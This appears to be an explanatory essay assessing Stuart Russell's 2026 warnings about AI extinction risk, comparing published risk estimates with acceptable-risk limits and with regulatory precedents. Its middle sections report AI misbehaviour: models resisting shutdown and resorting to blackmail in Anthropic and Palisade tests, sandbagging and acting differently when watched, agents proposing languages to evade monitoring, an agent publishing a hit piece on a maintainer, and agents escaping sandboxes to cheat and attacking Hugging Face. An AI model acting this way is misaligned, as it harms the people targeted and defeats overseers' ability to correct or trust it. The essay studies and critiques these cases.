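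A limit of one in 100 million per year works out to an average of 82 deaths a year worldwide. A limit of one per cent per year works out to 82 million, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes.

### Who says 10 per cent?

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. His is the clearest recent estimate because he named both the outcome and the period, which most people who give such figures do not.

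In 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, an outcome that could include a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his range as 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophic outcome. Whitworth listed Amodei's figure, Musk's 20 per cent and the 10 per cent of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as probabilities of catastrophic harm to humanity. In PC Gamer's extract, Russell attributed a 25 per cent estimate to the economist Daron Acemoglu, though the figure is usually credited to Amodei. He then said that leading experts and company heads were "all in this range", but their estimates were for different outcomes.

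Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, over a period that Fortune (2026) gives as three decades. In 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 per cent, but that he lowered his estimate to allow for colleagues who were less worried. Agreement among well-known researchers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because some of their estimates partly reflect their colleagues' views.

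*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, giving a 20 per cent chance in 2023 that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI. His estimate was more than twice as high, at 46 per cent, for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. In September 2026 he gave no number, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

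Individual estimates can also change quickly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his had risen from about 20 per cent to above 80 per cent in two years. At the extremes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99 per cent, and LeCun considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These estimates all concern future systems. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, so Russell was speaking loosely when he told Whitworth that "our AI systems" were too dangerous to allow.

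Surveys have also asked less famous researchers about the risk. In 2022, 48 per cent of 738 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. The following year, Katja Grace and colleagues asked a larger group how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was about 14 per cent because a minority gave much higher estimates. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers they contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

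The most careful attempt to settle the disagreement failed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for good ones. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. In a follow-up, the institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. After eight weeks, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent.

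The next table spreads each estimate evenly over its period and compares it with both limits.

| Estimate | Period | Per year | Multiple of Russell's limit | Multiple of Britain's "unacceptable" level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% (he said "over") | 10 years | 1.05% | 1,050,000 | 105 |
| Hinton, 10% to 20% | 30 years | 0.35% to 0.74% | 350,000 to 740,000 | 35 to 74 |
| Median researcher in 2023, 5% | 100 years | 0.051% | 51,000 | 5 |
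| Median AI expert in the tournament, 3% | 78 years | 0.039% | 39,000 | 4 |
| Median superforecaster, 0.38% | 78 years | 0.0049% | 4,900 | 0.5 |

Whether the risk from AI is acceptable depends about as much on the choice of limit as on the choice of forecaster. Even the superforecasters' estimate of the risk is thousands of times above Russell's limit. Under the British limit, the experts' estimate is unacceptable, but the superforecasters' falls in the middle band, where an operator may carry on as long as it keeps reducing the risk. A government that trusted the superforecasters and used the British limit would therefore regulate AI strictly but would not have to stop it.

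The superforecasters have since lost some credibility on AI. In 2022 they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. However, the institute found no clear relation between short-term accuracy and long-term worry, so the superforecasters' larger error is weak evidence about which group is right about extinction.

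### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Engineers calculate a reactor's risk from records of how often parts such as pumps fail. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 years, the emergency pump fails to start one time in 100, and its backup also fails one time in 100, the core overheats once in a million years. This calculation assumes the failures are independent, but at Fukushima one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators together.

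Nobody has such records for superintelligent machines. Assuming that the safeguards fail independently would also be much less safe, because a capable system trying to escape would look for the weak ones. Russell accepts much of this. According to Stellar Moments, he said that quantitative assessment is impossible while people do not understand how language models work, and that AI, unlike an earthquake, has malicious users who search for weak points.

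Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can come from past cases, a theory, or somebody's judgement. AI has never caused an extinction, and no theory predicts whether it will in the way that physics predicts an asteroid's path. The estimates therefore rest on judgement, which nobody can check for events this rare. If a forecaster says 1 per cent when the truth is 0.01 per cent, almost certainly nobody will ever detect the error.

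Several of the people who give estimates hardly defend them. Hinton told CNN that anyone who produces such a probability is making "a wild guess". Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune only that the risk was "not zero" and that anything more would be guessing. Axios noted that inside an AI company, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, dividing it by one in 100 million gives a ratio that looks far more precise than the estimate it is based on.

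Benthall (2026) makes a different objection in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. Risk analysts often multiply the probability of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is, but he thinks "AI" is too vague a term to count as a hazard. He also asks what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction. He is right that many published figures are unclear about the outcome. Hubinger's is clear, but nobody has described the hazard itself as exactly as an engineer describes a broken pipe.

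The argument has reached court in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where his lawyers wanted Russell as an expert witness. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him, calling his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, although Altman had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction as Russell. On 30 April 2026 the judge told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss extinction scenarios at the trial, as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports. That decision was not a finding about the danger, because the case was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit company.

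Russell answers the doubts by arguing that a developer's ignorance should count against it. In the IASEAI session he imagined an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers instead of building aeroplanes. When regulators ask for evidence of safety, the companies say they cannot give any because they don't know how the birds work, and admit that the birds keep eating passengers. No regulator would drop the requirement for that reason.

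This reply is strong because a claim of safety also needs a number. To meet Russell's limit over ten years, a company would have to show that the chance of extinction was below one in ten million, which it cannot do if the chance is unknowable.

Taken too far, the same demand could block anything whose dangers somebody can imagine. Physicists faced this problem in 1999, when some people feared that a new particle collider in New York might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Arnon Dar and colleagues pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without such a result. From this they calculated that the chance of catastrophe was below two in 100 million. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that even this bound allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, which he did not find reassuring enough. The collider went ahead,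 partly because there were also theoretical reasons to think the catastrophe impossible. AI developers have no comparable evidence of safety, and some of their senior staff think an AI catastrophe is likely enough to worry about.

Another weakness in the estimates, which has had less attention, is that a figure such as Hubinger's presumably includes a guess about what governments will do, whereas a reactor's calculated risk assumes that its safety systems are in place. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint on their website, that a single number does not distinguish people who think a catastrophe cannot be prevented from people who think it can be but won't be. A regulator would need at least two numbers from each forecaster, one with the proposed rule in force and one without it, and the difference between them would be more useful than either number alone.

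Rough estimates are enough for some decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares call even a 5 per cent risk a reason for extreme alarm. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says he is far too uncertain to defend any particular position on the risk, but he joined the scientific panel of a new institute for AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. His argument justifies research but does not settle how much risk to allow. The estimates are too rough to show whether AI is a hundred times or a million times too dangerous, but they give governments good reason to ask the companies for evidence.

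### Consent and the roulette image

Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries about a 17 per cent chance of death. Amodei's and Musk's figures are a little higher, and Pichai's is lower. Russell's comparison therefore roughly matches these figures, if one ignores the differences in what they measure.

The bigger difference is that a roulette player chooses to play. Russell made this point to Whitworth about "accelerationists", who oppose regulating AI because they want companies to build it as fast as possible. He asked who gave them the right to make the human race extinct "without asking us". Risk specialists have long treated consent as important. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) revisits the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of the question "How safe is safe enough?" In a 1969 article in *Science*, Starr estimated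 that people accept risks they choose, such as skiing, about 1,000 times more readily than equally beneficial risks that others impose on them. Psychologists later attributed much of this difference to dread and the chance of many deaths at once. The risk of extinction by AI would count as imposed, dreaded and capable of killing many people at once.

Legislatures and regulators accept the risk of nuclear power on the public's behalf, after hearings, and can withdraw their permission. People living near a power station do not consent individually. No legislature or regulator has agreed to any stated chance of extinction from AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that existing thresholds for AI are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. They describe what a dangerous model could do but do not set an acceptable chance of disaster.

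Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes rivals' models, each company can truthfully say that its own model adds little, even as the total risk keeps rising. That defence would fail under a reactor-style limit, which would apply to the total risk.

A national vote would not fully answer Russell's objection. The US Congress can accept a risk for Americans, but an American company's mistake could also kill everyone in India, where Russell was speaking.

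### Could the benefits justify the risk?

People accept reactors because they want electricity, and Starr thought they would tolerate larger risks for larger benefits. The companies expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for those benefits.

In his simplest example, AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction. People can stop using AI at any time and keep the income they have reached. A year of life today is worth six times a year's income. Let c be income as a multiple of today's, and suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, so that a year of life is worth 6 + ln c. Using AI for T years is then worth e<sup>−0.01T</sup> × (6 + 0.1T), which is highest when T is 40. By then incomes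 are 55 times today's level, and there is a 33 per cent chance that humanity has gone extinct.

That result depends on how much people value ever greater wealth. If a year of life is instead worth 7 − 1/c, extra income matters less as people get richer. They should then stop after about four and a half years, when incomes have risen by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4.4 per cent. Because a year of life can never be worth more than 7, a gamble on unlimited wealth is worth taking only if the chance of survival times 7 is more than 6. The risk must therefore be below one in seven, or 14 per cent, which is lower than the one-in-six risk from one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette.

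Longer lives raise the risk people would accept from AI more than greater wealth does. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years without raising their incomes, people who cared only about their own lifespan would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. Jones also finds that medical benefits sharply raise the acceptable risk, because people would be risking years of life to gain years of life. This is not an unreasonable view for somebody who is old or seriously ill.

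These calculations compare AI now with no AI, but most people who want a slowdown, including Russell, want AI to arrive later and be safer. Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, and AI would carry a one-off 10 per cent risk of extinction if it came today. The table shows how far that risk would have to fall to make waiting worthwhile under Jones's two ways of valuing income. Incomes rise 55-fold in the first case and without limit in the second.

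| Length of delay | Each doubling of income adds the same well-being | Extra income matters less and less |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Below 8.4% | Below 9.8% |
| 10 years | Never worthwhile | Below 8.6% |

In the first column, even complete safety would barely make up for a ten-year wait. A two-year wait is much easier to justify. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, and if he is even roughly right, a delay of that length would be worthwhile under either set of preferences. Faster medical progress would count against waiting, particularly for people with few years left.

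The example also leaves out everyone not yet born. Benthall, though sceptical of the whole debate, points out that the lives at stake include all those that might be lived before the sun burns out. Someone who gives much weight to those lives would wait far longer than ten years for a safer machine, since losing a few years of extra wealth is minor compared with losing the entire future.

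## The warning signs Russell pointed to

Russell thinks governments already have evidence that AI is dangerous and are not acting on it. He made this point with a thought experiment in Paris, where more than 800 researchers from 65 countries gathered at UNESCO's headquarters, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. He described a world whose AI systems had begun to fail their tests. People there would presumably stop and find out what was wrong.

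How much a failure proves depends on the test. When engineers bend an aeroplane's wing until it breaks, they know what load it will meet in flight, so a wing that breaks below that load is unsafe. Many AI tests have no such standard. Researchers build an unusual situation to find out whether a model will ever misbehave. A failure shows that it can, but not how often it will in ordinary use.

The examples Russell had given NDTV the week before were incidents on the open internet, not tests, and nobody had a full record of what people had told the AI systems to do.

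### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. (NDTV's report prints the name as "Maltbook".) People can read it, but its rules allow only agents to post. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that connects a language model to its owner's accounts and lets it carry out tasks. A text file called the "soul" document describes the agent's personality. The agent reads the forum at intervals and decides whether to post.

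Russell told NDTV that the agents were "already inventing their own religion", complaining that humans were watching them, and proposing to talk in a language people could not understand. Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", the point when machines begin to improve themselves beyond human control.

Posts about religion and private languages did exist. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an analysis of the site's early days, sorted posts into 118 topics and found several religious clusters, with keywords such as "eternal prompt" and "amen". The religion was called Crustafarianism, after OpenClaw's lobster theme. Three of the ten largest topics, however, consisted of standard commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68* lists several proposals for an "agent-only language" that would escape human monitoring. *Emergent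 Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Beltoft, Brach and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 500 posts that proposed new languages, some to evade oversight and others only to reduce the amount of text a model has to process.

It is much less clear who was behind the Moltbook posts. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes MIT Technology Review's judgment that even the posts bots wrote were "more puppetry than autonomy", because a person had set up each bot and told it how to behave. NDTV's own website carried a report, *Posts On Moltbook, A Social Network For Bots*, that people pretending to be agents had written the most dramatic posts. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site's database was also unprotected, so anyone could post as any agent.

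Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much people had intervened. An agent left alone posts at fairly regular intervals because it wakes on a schedule, whereas its owner might tell it to post at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.3. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li counted 15.3 per cent as autonomous (a ratio below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced (a ratio above 1).

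Li then traced six kinds of viral post to the first agent to post each, and none of those agents was clearly autonomous. The founder of Crustafarianism posted irregularly. Religious posts fell from 0.51 to 0.18 per cent of the total after the site closed for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents. Posts about secret languages fell less, from 0.75 to 0.48 per cent, and Li drew no conclusion about their origin.

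The method is clever but rough. An agent that reacts to events instead of a clock would also post irregularly, and an owner could write a religion into the instructions of an agent that posts every four hours. Li also gives two incompatible accounts of which agents returned first when the site reopened. In one, it was agents under human direction, because somebody had to reconnect them. In the other, it was scheduled agents, because they needed no attention. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the religion probably started with a person, and nobody has shown that the private languages started without one.

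Even a post that no human prompted would be hard to interpret. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes an agent that checked its own scheduled jobs and wrote about it, and calls this a sign of a "survival instinct". But human system administrators routinely make the same check for reasons unrelated to their own survival. Language models have also learned from many forum arguments and science fiction stories, so they will write forum posts that sound like both.

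One story from Moltbook would be serious if true. An owner reportedly told an agent to "save the environment", and the agent began flooding other agents with advice. When the owner intervened, it locked him out of his accounts until he shut it down. The Center for AI Safety uses the word "allegedly" in its account, and a reader asked whether the story might be a prank.

OpenClaw gives more reason for concern than the posts do. Peer (2026), in *International researchers warn of loss of control due to Open Claw*, reported from AI Safety Connect Day that critics worried about agents that had access to sensitive data and that people could hardly monitor. Bengio told the meeting that agents were "the very systems that are creating the major, catastrophic dangers". When the moderator asked who thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of humanity losing control of AI, almost everyone raised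 a hand, though people who doubt this risk had little reason to attend.

### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, as a volunteer. In February an OpenClaw agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change that would make Matplotlib slightly faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. He had also written up this task as practice for beginners. Willison (2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh.

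The post was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", according to Kerala Kaumudi's *'Artificial Intelligence is taking revenge, published "hit piece" against developer'* (2026). It accused Shambaugh of prejudice against non-humans and of insecurity about his "fiefdom", and used details of his past work and life against him. After other developers objected, the agent took the post down and wrote that it had "crossed a line". The rejected code turned out not to be worth having because the improvement depended too much on the machine that ran it.

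Russell described the agent's attack on Shambaugh to NDTV as revenge, and said it "was not something that any human being told him to do". Shambaugh was more careful in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He thought the agent had clearly written and uploaded the text, but he considered two explanations for why. Somebody might have ordered the attack or told the agent in advance to retaliate. Alternatively, the attack might have arisen from a soul document that described the agent as a helpful coding specialist and included OpenClaw's standard advice to "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking". An agent can also edit its own soul document, so its personality may drift without its owner noticing.

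In later posts, he reported that the agent's activity log ran day and night for 59 hours, with the attack about eight hours in, which suggests that no human was typing. The operator later came forward anonymously. According to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator described a setup with scheduled jobs, models from several companies, and very little supervision. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The soul document the operator shared included instructions for the agent not to back down when it was right and not to let humans intimidate it.

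Russell was probably right that nobody ordered the attack, although this rests largely on the word of someone with good reason to deny ordering it. But a person had told the agent to be combative, given it a blog and stopped watching. The operator had not lost control of the agent in Russell's sense, because they could have switched it off at any time. Because the agent used several companies' models, no single company could see everything it was doing.

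Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether a human ordered the post, since the agent wrote it either way, and one person with a hundred agents could do the same to thousands of people. He is right about harassment, but his point is less helpful for Russell's argument, which depends on machines acting against the wishes of the people in charge of them.

The damage was real but limited. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly when people had read its post instead of his. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story with quotations attributed to him that it later admitted an AI tool had made up. This second AI failure in the affair clearly did not involve an AI trying to escape human control.

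Russell also told NDTV that he receives emails from AI systems that claim to be conscious and demand rights. He called this "spontaneous behaviour", but an email cannot show that the behaviour was spontaneous, because a person may have asked a chatbot to write it or spent weeks talking to the chatbot about consciousness first.

### Blackmail and shutdown tests

Laboratory tests avoid this problem because researchers know exactly what they told the model. The Manila Times' *"GenAI risks overtake safety systems," says tech experts* (2026) reports that Bengio, at AI Safety Connect Day, described advanced models that would use blackmail or ignore a threat to somebody's life to avoid being shut down.

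The best-known results of this kind are in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic's researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email account and a goal to pursue there. The model could learn from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. The table shows how often five of the 16 models threatened to expose the affair.

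| Model | Runs that ended in blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% |

OpenAI's o3 did so in only 9 per cent of runs, in a version the researchers rewrote because o3 often misunderstood the original. In a still more artificial scenario, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and most models cancelled the call for help in at least some runs.

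Critics called the scenarios contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. Its researchers had deliberately closed off milder options and put the evidence of the affair where the model was bound to find it. They knew of no similar case in real use. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the models almost never misbehaved. The 96 per cent rate in this scenario is therefore not an estimate of how often an AI assistant would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office.

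A more serious objection is that the models recognised the scenario as a story and played the villain. Anthropic tested this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. If it had been playing along, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it considered tests. What a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but the result should worry anyone who hoped that models misbehave only when they are pretending.

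It also means that good results are hard to trust, whereas people in Russell's imaginary world knew when their systems had failed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, did much better on such tests, but its responses fairly often included remarks that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns that correspond to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more. Christiano said in his November 2026 Hinton Lectures that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Bengio has pointed to laboratory evidence of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a safety test than it could.

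Palisade Research, an American non-profit, studied shutdown more directly. In 2025 it gave models a series of maths problems and told them the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 runs and the other two in none.

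Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused. Palisade had told them to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible, without saying which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that the shutdown took priority, the ones they tested complied. Palisade then repeated its experiment with more models and clearer instructions. Most models resisted less, but in the most extreme case one still interfered with the shutdown in 97 per cent of runs. Confusion therefore explains a good part of the original result, but not all of it.

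Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers who badly wanted to find language relied on striking anecdotes and interpreted them generously. They asked for proper control conditions and less talk of what models "want". Anthropic and Palisade do report control conditions, which makes their work better than the ape studies, but headlines seldom mention the controls.

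### Anthropic's warning about "heinous crimes"

AFP's report of Russell's interview, which Courthouse News ran, mentioned Anthropic's warning from the previous week that its latest models could be nudged into knowingly helping, "in small ways", with "chemical weapon development and other heinous crimes". The quotation comes from a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean a model misusing its access to an organisation's systems, on its own initiative, in ways that could make a later catastrophe more likely.

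The passage AFP quoted concerns tests in which the model operates a computer through the screen, by clicking and typing as a person would. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were easier to misuse in that setting than the company would have liked. This fault is dangerous, but it is nearly the opposite of the one Russell fears, because the model did what people asked when it should have refused.

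Other findings in the report come closer to his concern. Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky steps without asking and, in rare cases, sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. When researchers told it to pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly, it was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other participants in the exercise. Anthropic, which was assessing its own product, judged the risk of sabotage to be "very low but not negligible", partly because it had found no sign that the model held dangerous goals consistently. A reader who saw only AFP's sentence would have thought the company much more alarmed than it was.

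### What happened later in 2026

Russell was still giving the warning in November, and by then he had much better examples than Moltbook. That month, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) said that the warning "rings true" and that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had "already crossed the line".

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes three incidents in which agents escaped the closed environments their developers or testers had put them in. The largest was the attack on Hugging Face. METR investigated it, concentrating on 7 to 13 July, and found that 1,200 agents had managed to communicate although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents leaving notes for one another.

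In another incident, OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board to solve tasks together, and at one point impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. The third incident happened during security tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, when an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Unlike the agent that argued openly with Shambaugh, this one invented several people to persuade a human maintainer to approve the code. It also sent harmful files to real people, which the institute had never seen an agent do.

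Techdirt objects that the word "rogue" misleadingly treats software as a person. METR's findings about the agents' purpose support this. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, and had devised a general method for obtaining the answer to any task in it without solving the task. They left their environment to cheat. But the word has little bearing on the danger, because Hugging Face had to deal with an attack by 700 agents regardless of why they left their environment.

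Even rare cheating leads to many incidents when a company runs thousands of agents. If agents cheated at random on 1 per cent of tasks, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. Cheating on a task is usually far less serious than breaking into another company's systems, but the Hugging Face attack began as cheating.

Training by reward could encourage such habits. If a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them earns reward in a thousandth of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn it on every task. More varied training could therefore favour general habits like this one. An honest habit of doing what users want could also be general, so this is no reason to avoid varied training, but it makes accurate grading more important.

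### A drive to escape?

A system with a drive to escape human control would resist people even when resisting did not help with its task. The Hugging Face attack is therefore not good evidence of such a drive, since the agents stood to gain a higher score. The strongest evidence comes from a variant of the blackmail test that Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In this variant, the model read emails saying that its replacement would share its values and be more capable. The replacement would have served the model's goals better, but Opus 4 still attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. Palisade likewise found that models resisted more when it told them they would never run again.

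The models in these tests may have acquired something like self-preservation, or they may have imitated threatened characters in the stories they learned from. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by removing such stories from a model's training data and repeating the tests. The difference matters little to the executive who receives the threat, but developers need to know it to choose a fix. Better training data might stop the imitation, but it would not stop a model from resisting shutdown whenever shutdown reduces its reward.

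Russell's theory predicts that capable systems will get around people who stand between them and a goal, even without a drive to escape, as the coffee robot shows. The Hugging Face agents did this on a large scale, so the event supports him far better than anything he cited in February, although people regained control of them. Careless deployment also contributed, because OpenAI had failed to keep the agents apart. That does not excuse the agents' training, since a well-behaved agent would have stayed where it was even when it was able to leave.

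Most of Russell's February examples were evidence of problems other than loss of control. Shambaugh's case involved poor supervision, and the "heinous crimes" involved a failure to refuse bad requests. Either problem could lead to a loss of control, but governments would address the first by holding owners responsible for their agents and the second by demanding better safeguards against misuse. In New Delhi, Tallinn worried that the public and policymakers were growing numb to warning signs, according to The Manila Times. Presenting Moltbook's religion as a warning sign probably made that worse, because anyone who later learned that a person had started it would have reason to doubt the next warning.

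## Would a disaster make governments regulate?

Russell has warned governments for years, but the head of one AI company has told him that warnings will not be enough. At the NDTV event in February, Russell said this person, whom he did not name, was so pessimistic as to call a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl the "best case", because it would push governments into regulating AI.

### Whose view it is

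Several outlets presented the remark as Russell's own prediction. NDTV opened its report by attributing to Russell the claim that only a disaster like Chernobyl could jolt world leaders into acting, and repeated the sentence under a video titled *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. The Indian outlet Madhyamam also changed the one company head to "some executives". Gardels quoted Russell attributing the view to a company head, but ended by hoping that Russell was wrong about it.

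In a December interview, Whitworth quotes Russell as saying of a disaster, "that's the only way we're going to get the regulation". It is unclear whether Russell was speaking for himself or still paraphrasing someone else. His actions suggest that he does not fully share the view, since he urged listeners of *The Diary Of A CEO* the same month to contact their political representatives, and in New Delhi he asked governments to set limits on risk.

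The story has changed little. In both the podcast and Whitworth's interview, the company head saw two possibilities: a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl that made governments regulate, or a much worse loss of control. The February version left out the worse alternative, so "best case" sounded more callous than it had in December. Russell restored the alternative that summer, when he said on the podcast Gardels drew on that it might be an irreversible catastrophe. The February wording also suggests that the speaker was not Amodei, because Russell contrasted Amodei's public statements with what "the other CEOs" had told him in private.

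The company head claims that governments will not regulate effectively without a disaster, and that they will after one. Geoffrey Hinton has added a third claim, that the disaster is coming. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports him saying that it is only a matter of time, and he repeated the warning two weeks later in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). He could be right about the disaster even if governments did nothing useful after it.

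### Russell's four scenarios

Russell described four possible disasters to Whitworth: a coordinated trading attack that causes a global recession, cyberattacks that bring down global communications, a war or civil conflict started by AI's influence on people's opinions, and a small engineered pandemic. People could cause any of these using AI as a tool, or AI systems could cause them as a "retaliatory warning" to people who tried to shut them down. He thought each could kill thousands or millions of people, directly or through economic collapse, and cost several hundred billion to trillions of dollars.

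Chernobyl is at the bottom of that range. About 30 people died within a few months, and a UN-backed study estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Belarus put its own losses over 30 years at $235 billion. A disaster that killed millions would be closer in scale to Covid-19.

Smaller events of all four kinds have already happened, mostly without AI, and they give some idea of how governments would respond.

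| Russell's scenario | A smaller precedent | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Trading attack | The "flash crash" of May 2010, when US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value within minutes and then largely recovered | Five weeks later, the regulator approved automatic trading halts for individual shares |
| Cyberattack on communications | NotPetya in 2017, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide and cost about $10 billion | US sanctions, and charges against six Russian officers in 2020 |
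| Conflict through influence on opinion | Violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar in 2017, which hate speech on Facebook helped to fuel | Facebook banned army leaders and hired more Burmese-speaking moderators |
| Engineered pandemic | The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans | A 2002 law on who may hold dangerous germs, and a large expansion of biodefence research |

None of these responses slowed the technology involved. Governments and companies mostly dealt with the particular weakness that caused the harm. If they treated an AI disaster the same way, a market crash would lead to new rules for stock exchanges, and a pandemic would lead to checks on companies that sell DNA. Both would be worth having, but neither would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

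### What Chernobyl changed

The company head's example, Chernobyl, is less encouraging than he seems to think. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires countries to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other covers emergency assistance. Governments could act this quickly partly because the agency had already published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

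Rules on reactor safety took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996, more than ten years after the accident. Countries in the convention report on the safety of their power stations and question one another about the reports, but nobody can fine a country for running a dangerous reactor.

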